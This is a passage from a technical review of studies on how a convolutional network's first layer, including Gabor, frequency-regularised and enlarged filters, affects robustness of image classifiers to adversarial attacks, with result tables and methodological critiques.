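This result is consistent with the much lower figure of 14.1% for replacing the first convolution in a finished network, where the later layers had learned to rely on robust filters and couldn't adapt. In this experiment, the later layers learned from the start to work with standard filters, for instance by averaging or subtracting the filters' outputs.

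The later layers can compensate for only so many layers with standard weights. With standard weights through stage 2, the ResNet's robust accuracy fell to 17.5%, and with standard weights much beyond that point, it did no better than guessing. VGG did no better than guessing once its first four convolutions had standard weights. Bakiskan and colleagues suggest that the perturbation grows so much in the frozen layers that the later layers can't learn from their output.

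Siddiqui and Breuel ran a similar test on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 and one-step adversarial training at 4/255. Leaving the first two modules standard gave poor robustness. Those modules contain several convolutions besides the first, so the result agrees with the lower rows of the table but doesn't show that the first-layer filters are necessary.

Random filters would be a harsher test than standard ones. The closest experiment is in *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training* (Walter, 2022), which compares standard and random features when adversarial training can adjust only batch normalisation. The filters in every layer stay fixed, so later filters cannot compensate for those in the first layer.

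Siddiqui and Breuel reset individual layers of trained networks to random weights, without retraining. Resetting early layers of a standard ResNet-50 tended to make it more robust, but usually reduced its clean accuracy a lot. This is consistent with the robustness of random filters in *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing*. But a damaged network can score better under attack simply because its answer depends less on the image, as the 10% score of a constant classifier shows.

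### Gabor filters and simulated visual cortex

One can also design a first layer to resist attacks, instead of copying filters from a robust network, and train the other layers with standard training. Greater robustness would show that the first layer can contribute to it, though not necessarily through filters like those that adversarial training produces.

Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2019), in *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness*, replaced up to the first three convolutional layers with layers whose filters must have the form

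$$G(x', y') = e^{-\sigma^2(x'^2+\gamma^2 y'^2)}\cos(\lambda x' + \psi)$$

where x′ and y′ are positions in the filter, rotated to one of several fixed angles. Training adjusts the width of the patch through σ and γ, the spacing of the stripes through λ, and their offset through ψ. Each filter also has a learned scale. Because these few numbers determine every weight, such a filter can't contain random speckle.

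Pérez and colleagues also added a penalty that rewards a large σ. They derived it from a limit on how strongly the layer can amplify any spatial frequency, and their proof uses the fact that

$$\max_f |\hat w(f)| \le \sum_u |w(u)|$$

The right-hand side is the L1 norm. As σ grows, the limit falls and the filter shrinks towards a single central weight. A penalty meant to control amplification therefore pushes the filter towards the same concentrated shape that l-infinity training produces on MNIST and often on CIFAR-10. The penalty affects only the filter's pattern, because the limit doesn't include the learned scale.

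Gabor layers consistently improved robustness to PGD attacks in tests of LeNet, AlexNet, VGG16 and a WideResNet on MNIST, street-view house numbers, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The penalty increased these gains. On some networks, the improvement was almost 18% at a perturbation size of 8/255. Combining the layers with adversarial training improved robustness further.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filter shape, because a Gabor layer also processes each colour channel separately and then combines the outputs with a 1 by 1 convolution. Gradient masking could also have inflated the measured robustness, since the attack was PGD.

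Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) imitated biology more closely in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness to Image Perturbations*. Their front end combines fixed Gabor filters with simulated nerve-cell responses and random noise. The noise may contribute to any gain, so the design is weak evidence about the effect of the filters alone. Bakiskan and colleagues list it among biologically constrained and other defences, which they say have either failed against attacks adapted to them or not matched adversarial training.

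### Frequency regularisation and a large first layer

*Improving Native CNN Robustness with Filter Frequency Regularization* (Lukasik, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2023) adds a penalty to ordinary training for filters that respond to high frequencies. *First Line of Defense* (Suresh, Nayak and Kalyani, 2025) compares its own design with this method at ε = 1/255, an eighth of the usual CIFAR-10 bound. In this comparison, frequency regularisation raised the accuracy of a small ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack from 12.4% to 29.1% and lowered clean accuracy by less than one point.

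That is a better tradeoff than smoothing by hand gives, probably because the network can adapt to the smoother filters as it trains. But the method changes filters in several layers, so we can't attribute the gain to the first layer.

Suresh and colleagues replaced the usual first layer with 256 filters, each 15 by 15, followed by max-pooling, which replaces each output with the largest value in the surrounding 5 by 5 area. They trained most of the networks on unaltered images. The table gives accuracy with the usual first layer and then with theirs.

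| Network and data | AutoAttack, ε = 1/255 | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 12.4% → 55.1% | 91.3% → 83.1% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 43.8% → 60.4% | 92.4% → 80.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0, CIFAR-10 | 42.2% → 62.3% | 92.3% → 87.1% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 1.0% → 21.6% | 65.3% → 54.9% |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 10.9% → 41.1% | 77.9% → 62.2% |
| ResNet-50, TinyImageNet | 24.1% → 28.1% | 69.7% → 61.0% |

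These gains are large, and the use of AutoAttack makes hidden gradients an unlikely explanation. However, AutoAttack is a general set of attacks that was not built for this layer.

The results for weaker attacks are also slightly concerning. On the modified EfficientNet, accuracy was 66.2% under 40 steps of PGD but 65.0% under the one-step fast gradient sign method. PGD should normally lower accuracy at least as much, as it did on the unmodified network. The new layer may make PGD's gradients less useful.

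Suresh and colleagues report that their ResNet-20 beats an adversarially trained network, which reached 36.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. The comparison is weak because Lukasik and colleagues trained that network on one-step attacks at 8/255. Mądry and colleagues' larger network, trained with PGD at the same bound, kept 44% accuracy at 8/255 and would keep at least that much under any smaller bound. The record at 8/255 is 75%, so a designed first layer is still far from replacing adversarial training.

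The most informative part of the study separates the three changes, using ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and PGD at 1/255:

| Change to the first layer | PGD | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2% | 91.3% |
| More filters | 29.9% | 91.2% |
| Max-pooling | 45.4% | 88.4% |
| Larger filters | 45.5% | 85.7% |
| Larger filters and more of them | 40.1% | 86.6% |
| More filters and max-pooling | 49.9% | 89.7% |
| Larger filters and max-pooling | 51.7% | 81.0% |
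| All three | 59.9% | 83.1% |

Max-pooling alone adds 18 points without changing the shape of the filters, and it lowers clean accuracy less than enlarging the filters does. A substantial part of the benefit therefore comes from what happens after the filters.

Suresh and colleagues expect larger filters to help because averaging over more pixels reduces noise. Averaging does reduce random noise, but not the effect of an l-infinity attack, which grows along with the signal. The large filters may help for another reason, such as losing fine detail or position. In *First line of defense* (2024), the preprint of the same study, the 15 by 15 filters also shrink VGG's first grid of outputs from 32 by 32 to 20 by 20. Halving the grid again during max-pooling raised AutoAttack accuracy from 56.9% to 60.4%.

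To show that the layer removes adversarial noise, they measured how much an attack changes the features after the first residual block. The standard network scored 22.7 and the full design 89.9, where higher means less change. But the measure divides the change by the brightness of the input image, not by the strength of the features, so a network could score better by making all its features smaller. Higher scores also don't always mean more robustness. Max-pooling alone scored higher than max-pooling with more filters (65.7 against 61.8) but was less robust.

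Resistance to random noise didn't always improve either. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 16/255, the new layer raised ResNet-20's accuracy from 73.3% to 78.4% but lowered VGG16's from 75.1% to 67.1%.

On ImageNet, the new layer gave no robustness without adversarial training. With one-step adversarial training at 4/255, a ResNet-50 with the new layer had 53.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 1.1% for one with the usual layer. This gap is too large to attribute to the new layer with confidence. The usual ResNet-50 had 26.2% accuracy under PGD, a simpler attack, so it had probably learned to resist PGD without becoming robust, a known risk of one-step training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues give 31.6% for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 at 4/255, which also suggests that this baseline failed.

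### What remains untested

The necessity result rests mainly on two CIFAR-10 networks with small first-layer filters, and each experiment ran only once. Repeating the experiments several times on ImageNet networks with 7 by 7 or 11 by 11 filters, using the same controls, would show whether later layers can compensate equally well for large, speckled filters.

MNIST needs its own test because of thresholding. One could freeze a standard first layer, including its biases, and train the rest of the network at ε = 0.3. If the later layers learned to threshold instead, single-weight filters in the first layer would be convenient but not necessary. If robust accuracy collapsed, the first layer would matter for robustness on digits in a way that it doesn't on photographs.

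Nobody appears to have varied one visible property of the filters at a time. The existing interventions simultaneously change how speckled the filters are, how much a single weight dominates, and how large the weights are. Researchers could adversarially train networks with a penalty that keeps the first-layer filters speckled, or one that stops any single weight from dominating, while holding each filter's L1 norm fixed relative to its typical output. Comparing robust accuracy across these networks would separate the effects of speckle and concentration from the effect of weight size.

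It would be easier to check the first layers of the networks that became robust through a gradient penalty or through training for aligned gradients, because those networks already exist. If those layers look standard, that would show that a network can be robust without the usual filters, and no one would need to freeze a layer to show it.
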